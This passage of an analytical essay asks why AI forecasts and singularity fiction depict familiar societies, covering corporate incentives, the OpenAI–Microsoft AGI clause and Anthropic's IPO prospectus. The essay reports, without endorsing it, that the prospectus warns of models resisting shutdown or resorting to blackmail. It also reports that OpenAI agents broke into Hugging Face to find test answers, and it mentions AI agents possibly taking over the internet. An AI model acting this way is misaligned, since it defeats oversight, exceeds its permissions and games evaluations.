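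An author who deliberately leaves out anything strange can produce the same result as one who could not imagine it. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) notes that the alien intelligence in *2001: A Space Odyssey* never appears, apart from its black monoliths. Clarke and Stanley Kubrick, who made the film, chose not to show the aliens, while Ward's students depicted theirs with legs, and in both cases the audience sees nothing very alien. Someone who has made a choice can usually say what the alternative was, as Vinge did in essays and interviews. Altman wrote about land prices and a "compute budget" for everyone in February 2025 and left them out of "The Gentle Singularity" in June, so he had at least thought of them. When an author has never described anything stranger anywhere, readers should seriously consider that the author had no stranger ideas.

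### What scenario writers settle in advance

Some familiar societies are part of the assignment. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technology, ran a contest for hopeful depictions of the year 2045. Entrants had to supply a timeline, answers to a set of questions, two short stories about a day in the life of their world and a piece in some other medium. The rules fixed the following in advance:

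- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector.
- The United States, the European Union and China keep a steady, if uneasy, balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
- The world is not a dystopia, and the future looks bright.

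The institute reasonably wanted futures that people might work toward. But the third rule required today's great powers to survive, so an entrant who expected AGI to dissolve nation-states could not say so without breaking the rules. The survival of those powers in the entries is therefore no evidence of what the entrants expected, however many entrants there were. The rules did not cover elections, wages, property or marriage, so how entrants depicted those is better evidence.

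*AI 2027* was written under no such limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. They said their goal was predictive accuracy but called the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, except that superhuman AI would be an even larger departure from past cases. They warned that their uncertainty grew substantially after 2026, when AI systems in the scenario begin to speed up AI research. They invented a leading American company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and imagined its rivals three to nine months behind, which also lets readers follow a single company.

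AI 2027 gives less detail as the society it describes becomes less familiar. It covers 2027 month by month, then gives 2029 and 2030 about a section each in both of its endings. In the gentler ending, Americans hold a presidential election in 2028, and the poor later live on a basic income while the stock market soars. In the other, the machines exterminate humanity and keep some engineered, humanlike creatures, which sit in offices all day and approve of everything they see on their screens. The authors evidently had no trouble imagining an unfamiliar society and were willing to publish it, but they wrote only a few lines about what living in it would be like.

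Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, covered a longer period in "A History of the Future, 2025–2040", also from 2025. He deliberately made it extremely specific because he preferred concrete guesses to general descriptions of trends. His three installments cover about two years, then three, then ten. It is reasonable for a forecaster to write less per year about the 2030s than about next year, because he knows less about them. But readers then spend most of their time in the part of the future that most resembles the present, and imagine the rest themselves.

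### Clark's lecture and Clark's story

A short story and a month-old forecast by the same person make a better test than the scenarios do, and one 2026 newsletter came very close to providing both. *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026) printed a lecture that Jack Clark had given at Oxford on 20 May, followed by a piece of fiction. In the lecture, he challenged his audience to tell him "how the world stays normal". He thought an AI system might be able to build its own successor within two years. If that happened, he said, anything he predicted "would sound truly crazy", such as a machine economy that separates from the human one, science based on technologies that no person developed, and ten years of change in a single year.

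In "As I Lay Dreaming", two parents have their dying daughter put into suspended sleep because nobody can yet cure her. The evening before, they watch a cooking show on the couch. The next day, the father drives her to the clinic and parks the car. The parents raise their son and take family holidays, and many years later the machines learn how to heal her. Clark covers the transformation of the world in a few lines. Wars happen, but not where the family lives, and the family gets through financial upheavals without going hungry or risking the loss of its home.

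Some of this is necessary to the plot. The daughter needs parents to come back to, and the family must love one another in a way readers recognize, so that readers share the grief. Even the limits of medicine matter to the last line, where the girl wakes up, laughs and tells her family how old they look. The line only works if her parents have aged normally in a world whose machines can cure the dying. But the plot doesn't need the cooking show or the parking lot. Clark chose them, presumably because they make the loss feel as if it could happen this week.

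A person who read only Clark's story would think he expected a much calmer future than the one he described in his Oxford lecture. The two don't contradict each other, since the lecture is mostly about the economy and science and the story is about one household. Clark also said that he was trying to imagine a positive singularity, which rules out some of the worse upheavals. Both pieces appeared in the same newsletter, so he is unlikely to have changed his mind between them, and the story's form and hopeful purpose must account for most of the difference.

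### Two books that went further

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), a novel made up of nine linked stories, follows the Macx family through the singularity. Machines take apart much of the inner solar system to build computers. A new economy, Economics 2.0, replaces markets as people know them, and nobody can take part in it and remain human. Some of the characters travel to another star as software, in a ship about the size of a soft-drink can. Readers of the magazine *Locus* voted it the best science-fiction novel of its year, so its strangeness did not put off readers used to the genre.

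Stross kept the family recognizable. Manfred Macx has a disastrous marriage, his daughter uses a shell company to escape her mother's control, and his grandson resents them both. Readers who have lost track of the economy can still tell who is angry with whom. Stross also kept lawsuits and, late in the book, an election campaign on a floating colony at Saturn, so that readers can follow a dispute about the fate of humanity. The most powerful mind in the family's life looks like a robot cat. Stross explained on his blog in 2013 that a vastly superior intelligence uses the cat as a puppet because people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a furry toy. He solved Campbell's problem by never showing the intelligence behind the puppet. He also noted that horrible things happen to most of humanity in the background of what can pass for an optimistic book.

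The economist Robin Hanson wrote *The Age of Em* (2016) as nonfiction, so he needed no characters. It describes a world in which "ems", human minds copied into computers, do nearly all the work. The economy doubles every month or so. Most ems descend from a few hundred very productive people, and a typical one thinks about a thousand times as fast as we do, works for most of its waking life and earns barely enough to keep running. An em can copy itself for an afternoon's task and end the copy in the evening. Childhood becomes rare, and clans of copies take over much of what families did. Ordinary humans are retired and live on their investments.

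Hanson kept wages, rents, firms, cities, gossip and status in his society of ems, which are copies of human minds. He chose ems over AI that programmers design from scratch partly because he could apply what economists and psychologists already know about people. He guessed that the em era might last only a year or two of ordinary time, and he too had little to say about what would follow, because that knowledge would no longer apply.

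Stross changed the market but kept the family, and Hanson did the reverse. Each kept what his method depended on. If every depiction had to contain the same familiar core, we would expect them to have kept the same things.

### Which parts a story needs

A story needs somebody whose wishes a reader can understand, and enough stable rules for the reader to guess what might happen next. It also can't change everything at once, because readers assume that whatever the author doesn't change works as it does in their own world. To meet these requirements, a story mostly has to keep love, fear, rivalry and some kind of household, but not any particular constitution or labor market. In *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969), Ursula K. Le Guin described a people who have no fixed sex, which alters marriage, parenthood and politics together. Readers can follow the book because a visitor from another planet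 narrates much of it and misunderstands a great deal of what he sees.

So when a story keeps families and meals, the needs of storytelling are often enough to explain why, and a reader learns little about what the author expects. When it keeps elections, mortgages and office jobs, a reader has reason to ask whether the plot would work without them. Clark could have made the city or the machines the owner of the family's home by changing a few words. Length also matters, since Stross had a whole novel to teach readers a new economy, while Clark had about as many words as a newspaper column.

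Altman and Amodei can't use this defense, because "The Gentle Singularity" and "Machines of Loving Grace" have no heroes or plot. Either author could have added a paragraph on who will own the robots without confusing anyone.

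## Who gains commercially from a familiar future, and who from a strange one?

Altman and Amodei each had a company to finance and products to sell, rather than a plot to protect. People who sell a new technology often make it look like the one it replaces, and a calm essay about the future can make AI seem familiar in the same way. But investors will not put hundreds of billions of dollars into a technology they expect to leave the economy much as it is. So it isn't obvious whether an AI company would rather have people picture a familiar future or a strange one.

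### Edison's imitation of gas

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan in September 1882. Gas companies had lit New York for decades, and customers knew how to use gas and how they would pay for it. In *When Innovations Meet Institutions* (2001), Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas describe how closely Edison copied gas lighting, even when this cost him money or made his product less impressive.

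| Feature | What he copied | What it cost him |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Lamps about as bright as a gas jet | The most visible advantage of electricity, since he could have made stronger lamps |
| Wires | Underground, like gas mains | Slow, expensive digging, when telegraph companies hung their wires from poles |
| Supply | One central station for a whole district | Years of work, when he could already sell generators to single buildings |
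| Billing | By meter | Months of free current for early customers, because he had no working meter ready |
| Fittings | Lampshades | A part he didn't need, since shades kept drafts off a flame |

Some of these choices had other advantages; buried wires, for instance, were safer than overhead ones. But Edison wrote in his notebooks that his object was "to effect exact imitation of all done by gas". One friendly newspaper reviewer, standing in the street, could not tell the bulb from a gas lamp, as Hargadon recalls in CapRadio's *Designing The Revolution*.

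Hargadon and Douglas use the term "robust design" for a design that buyers understand at once because it resembles something familiar, but that leaves room for uses with no precedent. Edison's customers thought they were buying a better gaslight. The same kind of electrical network later ran elevators, factory motors and refrigerators, and it changed when people worked and how they kept house. Anyone who judged electricity's future by how ordinary the first lamps looked would have badly underestimated it.

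AI companies use similar methods. Microsoft sells its AI assistant under the name Copilot, which implies that a person is still in control. A manager can buy it without reorganizing staff. When Altman writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, he may be making superintelligence seem familiar, as Edison did with the electric bulb when he fitted a shade. But Altman is making a claim about society that could be false, and Edison made no such claim. The Edison case shows that a seller may have good reason to make a new thing look familiar, but not that any particular author did so without believing it.

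### The clause that ended at AGI

Altman made some of his calmest forecasts to business audiences in 2024. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, he said that AGI would change the world, and jobs, "much less than we all think", according to CNBC Africa's *Tech execs say a type of AI that can outdo humans*. VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* reported that in another conversation there, beside Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, he predicted that the world would "freak out for two weeks" and then return to normal. In the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024), he also compared AI with the better tools people had acquired before. In December, he told the New York Times DealBook Summit that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", according to The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*.

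Throughout that year, OpenAI had a contract that took away Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology once it reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording through OpenAI's announcements:

- In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as preferred partner. Its charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.
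- In 2023, the two companies agreed on a financial test, which The Information revealed in December 2024. OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
- In October 2025, they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first.
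- In April 2026, they agreed that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive license to models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI would share revenue with it through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the clause is dead.

The clause gave OpenAI a reason to set the bar for AGI low. If people expected AGI to be a modest milestone that might arrive soon, OpenAI could plausibly declare that it had reached it and be free of much of what it owed Microsoft. Microsoft, its largest backer, gained under the clause if people expected AGI to bring a new industrial revolution. Nadella said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025 that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to announce AGI by itself, and that the real test was whether the world economy was growing by 10 percent a year.

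Both men said what suited their companies, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Altman's remarks could not have met the financial test, and they could even have been awkward for OpenAI in a dispute, because a system that hardly mattered would have had trouble earning $100 billion. In the same month as the DealBook interview, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing dropping the clause to attract more investment from Microsoft, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use it. Altman also still expected radical change, but he expected it later, with superintelligence. He told the summit that many of the safety concerns would not arise at the moment AGI arrived.

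OpenAI did know that casual remarks about AGI could have contractual consequences, as Altman's footnote of February 2025 shows. The end of the clause allows a rough check on whether the contract was his main reason for playing AGI down. If it was, he should have stopped once the clause ended. In July 2026, three months after it ended, he announced that the singularity had begun, which fits. But a month later he was explaining how much he had underestimated the inertia of the economy, and the clause could not have been his reason for saying that. It may have encouraged his remarks in 2024, but he evidently had other reasons too.

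One of those reasons may have been the audience. Between Davos and DealBook, he spoke at Stanford, where someone asked him about the dangers of AGI. In Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he says he is concerned about the dangers people overlook, particularly whether society can adapt quickly enough. He told executives who might buy his software that AGI would change less than they thought, and told students that it might change things too fast. He was answering different questions, and the two views are compatible, but a reader who had only the Davos remarks would have missed his concern about the pace of change.

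### Research on economic harm

A company can also make the future look familiar by publishing less. In December 2025, Wired cited four anonymous people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. They said the change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the company's economic research team. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues as he left that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and working as OpenAI's de facto advocacy arm.

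OpenAI rejected this account. A spokesman told Wired that the team did rigorous work to help the public understand how AI was shaping the economy, including where disruptions might arise. The company said it had widened the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist in 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff after the departures that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was itself putting AI into the world.

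Kwon's memo is consistent with either explanation, since a company might talk about solutions whether it wanted to bury bad news or felt responsible for it. The four sources may also have known one another and shared a grievance. A list of the studies the team finished, with the date each was published or dropped, would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI had published uncomfortable findings before. In *GPTs Are GPTs* (2023), its researchers estimated that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers. Four months after Wired's report, the company also proposed the safety-net programs and taxes that a government would want if many people lost their jobs.

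If the sources are right, readers of OpenAI's research would get a misleading picture even if every sentence in it were true. Suppose the team finished ten studies, five reassuring and five worrying, and the company released all the reassuring ones but only one of the worrying ones. The public would see five reassuring studies out of six and would reasonably conclude that the labor market was coping well. Outsiders can't see the unreleased studies, so they depend on people like Cunningham to learn that some are missing.

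This is the best evidence of a commercial motive among the AI cases, because a named insider described the pressure while he still worked there. But it concerns unemployment and similar harms, which voters have known for centuries. Nobody has reported that OpenAI held back a study because the society it described was too strange.

### The prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had discussed how lawyers would word a warning that the company might end civilization, and included a draft of one.

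Anthropic's public filing has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that went public in June, according to an Associated Press story in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that an earlier draft seen by Reuters had 80 pages of risks out of 261, and only 48 about the business. The public version therefore has 13 more pages of risks than the draft, but their share of the document fell from 31 to 28 percent.

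The risks listed in Anthropic's IPO filing include models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and accidents that might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the list "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company about to go public.

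Mowshowitz read the same document and found it too tame. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission and still sound "as much as possible like a normal company", and that it played down the danger "quite a lot". The document mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and made alignment problems look like routine engineering.

The wording gives him some support. In the sentence most newspapers quoted, Anthropic discusses *concerns* that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that some of them exist "within our organization". A company can write this without committing itself to any view of how likely the danger is. Amodei has been more definite and, as Nolan notes, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity between 10 and 25 percent. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able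 to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

Nolan and Mowshowitz disagree mostly because they compare the prospectus with different things. A mention of extinction is astonishing next to the filings of software companies, but the prospectus is much milder than Amodei's essays. Mowshowitz cannot mean that Anthropic hid its peculiarities altogether, since the company claimed to take a "different approach from that of a typical company" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

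### Why lawyers list everything

American law explains much of the length. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the company's registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one it should have included. The company is liable even if the mistake was honest. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen, up to the offering price. Courts also tend to forgive an optimistic forecast if the company printed specific warnings beside it. Congress gave established public companies extra protection for their forecasts, but it doesn't cover a first sale of shares, so a company going public needs the warnings more.

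Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it was offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. If a disaster not mentioned in the prospectus halved the share price, buyers could claim around $40 billion. Even if the company's lawyers put the chance of such a claim at one in a million, a paragraph that prevented it would be worth about $40,000. They would therefore include the paragraph whether management thought the disaster likely or nearly impossible, and a reader can't tell from its presence which management believes. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common.

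The State of AI, a small online outlet, took the opposite view. It argued that talking about existential risk had been easy for Anthropic while it helped set the company apart from its rivals, but that a risk factor deserves more trust because it is a legal statement "made under liability". That argument holds for false reassurance, which could cost Anthropic billions. But an exaggerated warning carries very little legal risk, because shareholders rarely sue a company for being too pessimistic before its shares rose.

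Liability explains the warning about extinction less well than the others, because nobody would be left to sue. The lawyers may have worried that after a lesser accident, shareholders would ask why the company had not mentioned what its chief executive was saying in public. The law also doesn't require 93 pages, since SpaceX, which owns an AI developer and faces the same rules, wrote less than half as much. The comparison is imperfect because most of SpaceX's business is rockets and satellites, but some of the extra length was probably Anthropic's own choice.

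The prospectus reveals more about the society in which shareholders would collect their returns. Anthropic expects economic disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude". According to Reuters, the September draft argued that AI could reshape the economy more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet had. Investors need to believe something like this. *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, in The Business Times, reported that Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing. That is about eleven years of revenue at October's rate, and Anthropic could hardly keep those promises if AI changed the economy only a little.

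Yet a share has value only if courts enforce contracts, companies answer to their owners and governments let shareholders keep the profits. An author who sells shares has to assume all of this, much as entrants to the Future of Life Institute's contest had to assume that the great powers survived. Anthropic mentions threats such as new taxes on AI and possible nationalization, but as risks to the business, not as what it expects. A future in which machines transform the economy but property law stays the same suits investors best, and Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" describes something close to it.

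Despite its warnings, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, after investors had asked for several times the number on offer. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. That was less than the $2 trillion newspapers had mentioned in September, but shares in other AI companies had also been falling, so no one can say how much of the difference was due to fear of what the models might do. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was whether misbehaving models would prevent the company from growing (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). Investors know how to price that risk, since it concerns next year's revenue.

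Extinction is different, because it makes all investments equally worthless. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. If an investor sees a 20 percent chance of that and otherwise expects $150 from one investment and $120 from another, their expected values fall to $120 and $96, but the first is still worth 25 percent more. Someone who took the danger seriously might decide to spend the money now, and might have strong moral objections to the company. But for someone who is only choosing between investments, a warning about extinction gives less reason to avoid the company than a warning about losing two large customers.

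### How a frightening future sells

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025, that the heads of AI companies gain from warning about their own machines. They look indispensable, because only they seem able to protect the world from what they are building. They can also justify enormous valuations, since "normal business metrics become irrelevant" for anyone who is making humanity's last invention. He thinks they benefit, too, when talk of extinction distracts legislators from present harms. On this theory, predictions of a strange future serve the companies, while predictions of a familiar one would make them look like ordinary software firms with very high costs.

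O'Sullivan describes the incentives well, but he offers little evidence of what particular investors or executives were thinking. He says that talk of superintelligence explains why Microsoft would put $13 billion into OpenAI. But under its contract, Microsoft would lose its rights once such a system arrived, which suggests it was paying for the products that would come before. Microsoft may also have expected that the system would never arrive, or that it would have made a large profit by then, since the 2023 test for its arrival required $100 billion of profit.

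He also thinks that companies like to put AGI five to twenty years away, which is soon enough to attract investment but lets them put off being held accountable. This fit many older forecasts, but it doesn't fit the June 2025 essay in which Altman writes that the takeoff has already started.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He had in mind academics and journalists who accept a company's inflated claims and turn them into warnings. For example, a critic who warns that a social network can control what its users think repeats what the network tells advertisers, and may persuade them to buy more ads.

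Vinsel was writing about critics, but people now also apply "criti-hype" to companies that warn about their own products. These warnings could affect buyers in the same way, since a model that can break into any computer is attractive to an army or a security firm. But a warning is hype only if it overstates what the machine can do. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. After an incident like that, a company that warns about autonomous hacking may be reporting what happened, and calling its warning criti-hype assumes without proof that the company is exaggerating.

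Sellers sometimes frighten people on purpose. In late 2024, the San Francisco start-up Artisan put up billboards for its AI sales agents with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". Its chief executive told the news site SFGATE that they were "somewhat dystopian, but so is AI". He has also said that he doesn't really want people to stop hiring humans. Artisan advertised a stranger future than he wanted because it was small and needed attention, which a familiar future would not have attracted. A well-known company has less to gain from such a slogan, and it risks upsetting more employees, customers and senators.

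OpenAI wrote the strangest text of this kind for its own investors. When it took outside money through a company with capped profits, it warned them that they might lose everything and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", explaining that it may be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This goes well beyond anything about property and work in "The Gentle Singularity". In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine joked about a future in which "capitalism came to an end" after OpenAI paid its investors what it owed them and then built an AI so good for humanity that nobody needed any Microsoft products.

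The warning can be read as a boast, since only a very powerful technology could abolish money. It also gave OpenAI legal protection, and investors could learn from it that a nonprofit board might put its mission before their returns. It's also possible that OpenAI's founders meant it. The warning evidently didn't deter the investors, and the end of money, like extinction, would hurt holders of any other company's shares just as much.

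### The same company, several audiences

These cases suggest what a company would like particular people to expect, but they don't show a general preference for familiar or strange futures.

| Audience | What the company wants from them | The future that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that buy software | Orders | Better tools, with the same jobs and managers |
| Investors | Money for computing | Enormous growth, with shares and courts intact |
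| A partner whose rights end at AGI | Release from the contract | AGI soon, and not very important |
| People who have never heard of the company | Attention | Something alarming |

It is harder to say whether a company gains by showing legislators a familiar future or a strange one, because it may want to prevent one law and obtain another. An author who publishes an essay on the open web addresses all these audiences at once, which may be one reason Altman and Amodei both combine astonishing machines with ordinary elections or families.

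The table is useful only if readers commit to its predictions before reading a text. For example, it implies that a company would not warn investors that their shares may become meaningless. OpenAI gave that warning, so either the table is wrong about investors or something other than profit influenced the warning. If readers explain the warning away as a clever boast, the table could fit anything a company wrote and would no longer predict anything.

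## How much of the familiarity is sincere prediction?

An author who benefits from a calm picture of the future may still believe it. There are good reasons to expect society to change more slowly than technology, and many people who don't sell AI expect this too.

### Why society might change slowly

Amodei counts human laws and habits among the limits on what intelligence can speed up. In "Machines of Loving Grace" he mentions nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as technologies that rules or misplaced fears have held back. He gave a more exact example in June 2026, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years with American or European regulators. If scientists needed five years to find a drug and regulators took another seven and a half, patients would wait 12.5 years. If AI made the search a hundred times faster, they would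 still wait about 7.6 years.

But legislators can change the rules, and Amodei wants them to. He suggests that regulators prepare to accept trials with fewer patients and to let AI models replace some animal tests. He also thought in 2024 that intelligence would eventually get around its other limits. His argument therefore supports a delay, which he is trying to shorten.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades. Their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method from the products people build with it, and both from the slow process of reorganizing work around those products. Factory owners took about forty years to get much out of electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and train their workers differently. Hospitals and other places where mistakes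 can do serious harm adopt new software especially slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many future jobs will consist of supervising AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial. They weren't selling an AI model, but they had written a book called *AI Snake Oil* and had a reputation as skeptics to maintain.

They and Amodei agree that society lags behind technology but disagree about how far. In "The Adolescence of Technology", his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei expects many of the social consequences to come "a few years" after the technology. He thinks AI might surpass everyone within one or two years but take up to five to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs. He says slow adoption will "merely buy us time", because start-ups will help old firms use AI or else replace them. History doesn't settle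 this disagreement, because people had to redesign factories to use electric motors, while AI may be able to do much of the work of installing itself.

### Forecasters with less to sell

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events. Some panelists make their living from AI, but most of the others have no obvious commercial reason to make the future look calm. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance of the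 panel agreeing by 2100. If that happened, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

This shows that people can sincerely expect slow change, but mostly because they expect AI to develop slowly. A panelist who expects AGI in 2050 may think that society will be transformed in 2051. Altman and Amodei hold a different belief, that powerful AI will arrive within years and that elections or families will still be familiar afterward.

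The panelists also expect AI to have a large impact. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Experts gave level 8 a 35 percent chance, the highest of any level, and gave levels 9 and 10 another 35 percent combined. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Their forecasts of AI's abilities may still be too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

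Private life is the part of society that Altman most clearly expects to last. But about 68 percent of the experts and 51 percent of the superforecasters thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years. People who find relationships harder may still marry and raise children, but the experts are more worried about relationships than Altman is in "The Gentle Singularity."

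The economists' forecasts are better evidence about society after powerful AI, because researchers asked them to assume that it arrives soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, slightly faster than official forecasts. Economists and company employees had the same median growth forecast, which suggests that people don't need a commercial motive to expect continuity.

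The researchers then described a world in which, by 2030, AI writes prizewinning novels, finishes years of research in days and runs robots that can find their way around any home or factory. Economists gave this a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that even in that world, they expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. They also expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work, compared with about 62 percent now, and the richest tenth to own 80 percent of all wealth, the highest share since 1939.

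Academic economists, who don't sell AI, expect a tamer economy than Amodei does, even though he wrote that "tame is good". They expect growth of 3.5 percent a year, while in January he thought 10 to 20 percent might be possible. After ten years, an economy would be 41 percent larger at 3.5 percent growth, 2.6 times as large at 10 percent, and more than six times as large at 20 percent.

Economists who expect growth to stay near historical rates give ordinary reasons. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* lists trade tensions, an aging population, falling immigration and the difficulty of building power plants and data centers. These could slow growth, though robots that can work in any factory should make an aging population matter less. Some economists may have stayed near historical rates because they had no model of a sharp break, much as the IPCC's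 authors held the flow of ice constant. The forecasts also don't cover elections, courts or marriage, but they do show that an informed person can sincerely expect a familiar economy even with very advanced machines.

### Four tests of sincerity

Whether a particular author holds this belief is a separate matter. Nobody can read an author's mind, but a sincere forecast and a convenient one should leave different records:

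- **Audience:** does the author tell customers, investors, students and legislators the same thing? Emphasis can vary with the question, but the statements should not contradict one another.
- **Argument:** does the author argue for continuity or just assert it? An argument takes work and gives critics something to refute. An author who only wants calm readers can stop at the lakes.
- **Cost:** does the author give up anything that would be foolish to give up if the forecast were false?
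- **Incentives:** does the author keep saying it after it stops being useful?

A sincere author can still fail one of these tests, because people change their minds and may expect things they have no way to bet on.

### Amodei from 2024 to 2026

Amodei argues his case well, although not all his arguments favor continuity. He gives detailed reasons for a limited pace in biology, and in 2024 he thought that people would stay employed for a while because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. By January 2026, he thought that this principle might fail if AI was thousands of times more productive than people, since even a tiny cost of dealing with a person could make the trade not worthwhile. Farmers displaced by earlier machines found work in factories, but Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against the same recovery this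 time, because AI can learn the new jobs too.

He is no more confident about government. In the same essay, he writes that democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that its social contract may stop working if people lose that leverage. He hopes democracy will prove the only viable form of government for a good future, but this is a claim about what a good future requires. In light of the January essay, the elections and judges in "Machines of Loving Grace" look like a condition of success, and reading them as a forecast would overstate his confidence in democratic government.

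Amodei's record with different audiences is harder to judge. Zvi thought the January essay was for people who know the basics of AI but have not thought much about it, roughly the audience Drake Thomas had described for the 2024 essay. Yet in January Amodei told them to expect "a very weird world", and asked whether AI might invent a religion and convert millions, or whether people might let AI tell them what to do and say at every moment. Newcomers could apparently accept a stranger picture than the 2024 essay gave them, so its tameness probably had more to do with its purpose than with what its readers could accept. Amodei also wrote that he had always tried to tell the truth about AI but was now doing so "more explicitly and with greater urgency".

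In June, Amodei was franker about policymakers. He and others had strongly suspected for years that AI would reshape all of policy, as the industrial revolution had. But officials saw something closer to a new consumer app, so Anthropic asked for disclosure rules, export controls and better data on jobs. These were "not enough", but they "felt like all that was possible". He also had a better reason for asking for so little, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take and an early law might have missed them. Still, an official who judged Anthropic's expectations by its requests would have underestimated them. The prospectus, which refers cautiously to "concerns", was also milder than his essays. None of this contradicts his forecasts, but some audiences learned much more about them than others.

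It is hard to find anything Amodei has given up because he believes society will stay familiar. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That is a large sacrifice only if AI doesn't soon make money unimportant, so the pledge would be good evidence that he expects property to remain recognizable if he had already kept it at some expense. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If his own account is right, it mainly shows that he takes the dangers seriously, and someone can fear AI without expecting families and courts to survive it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's safety commitments had "held up pretty well", but the company was then still at level two of its own safety scale, and the stricter levels did not yet apply.

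Amodei has been fairly consistent as his incentives changed. Ojha points out in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei argued for regulation while OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up and after Anthropic took the lead. A leader can benefit from rules that burden its rivals, but a company that is behind usually wants fewer rules. Amodei says Anthropic likewise gave the same cautious advice whether or not worrying about AI was popular. Quartz nevertheless found that the January essay also read as "a positioning statement".

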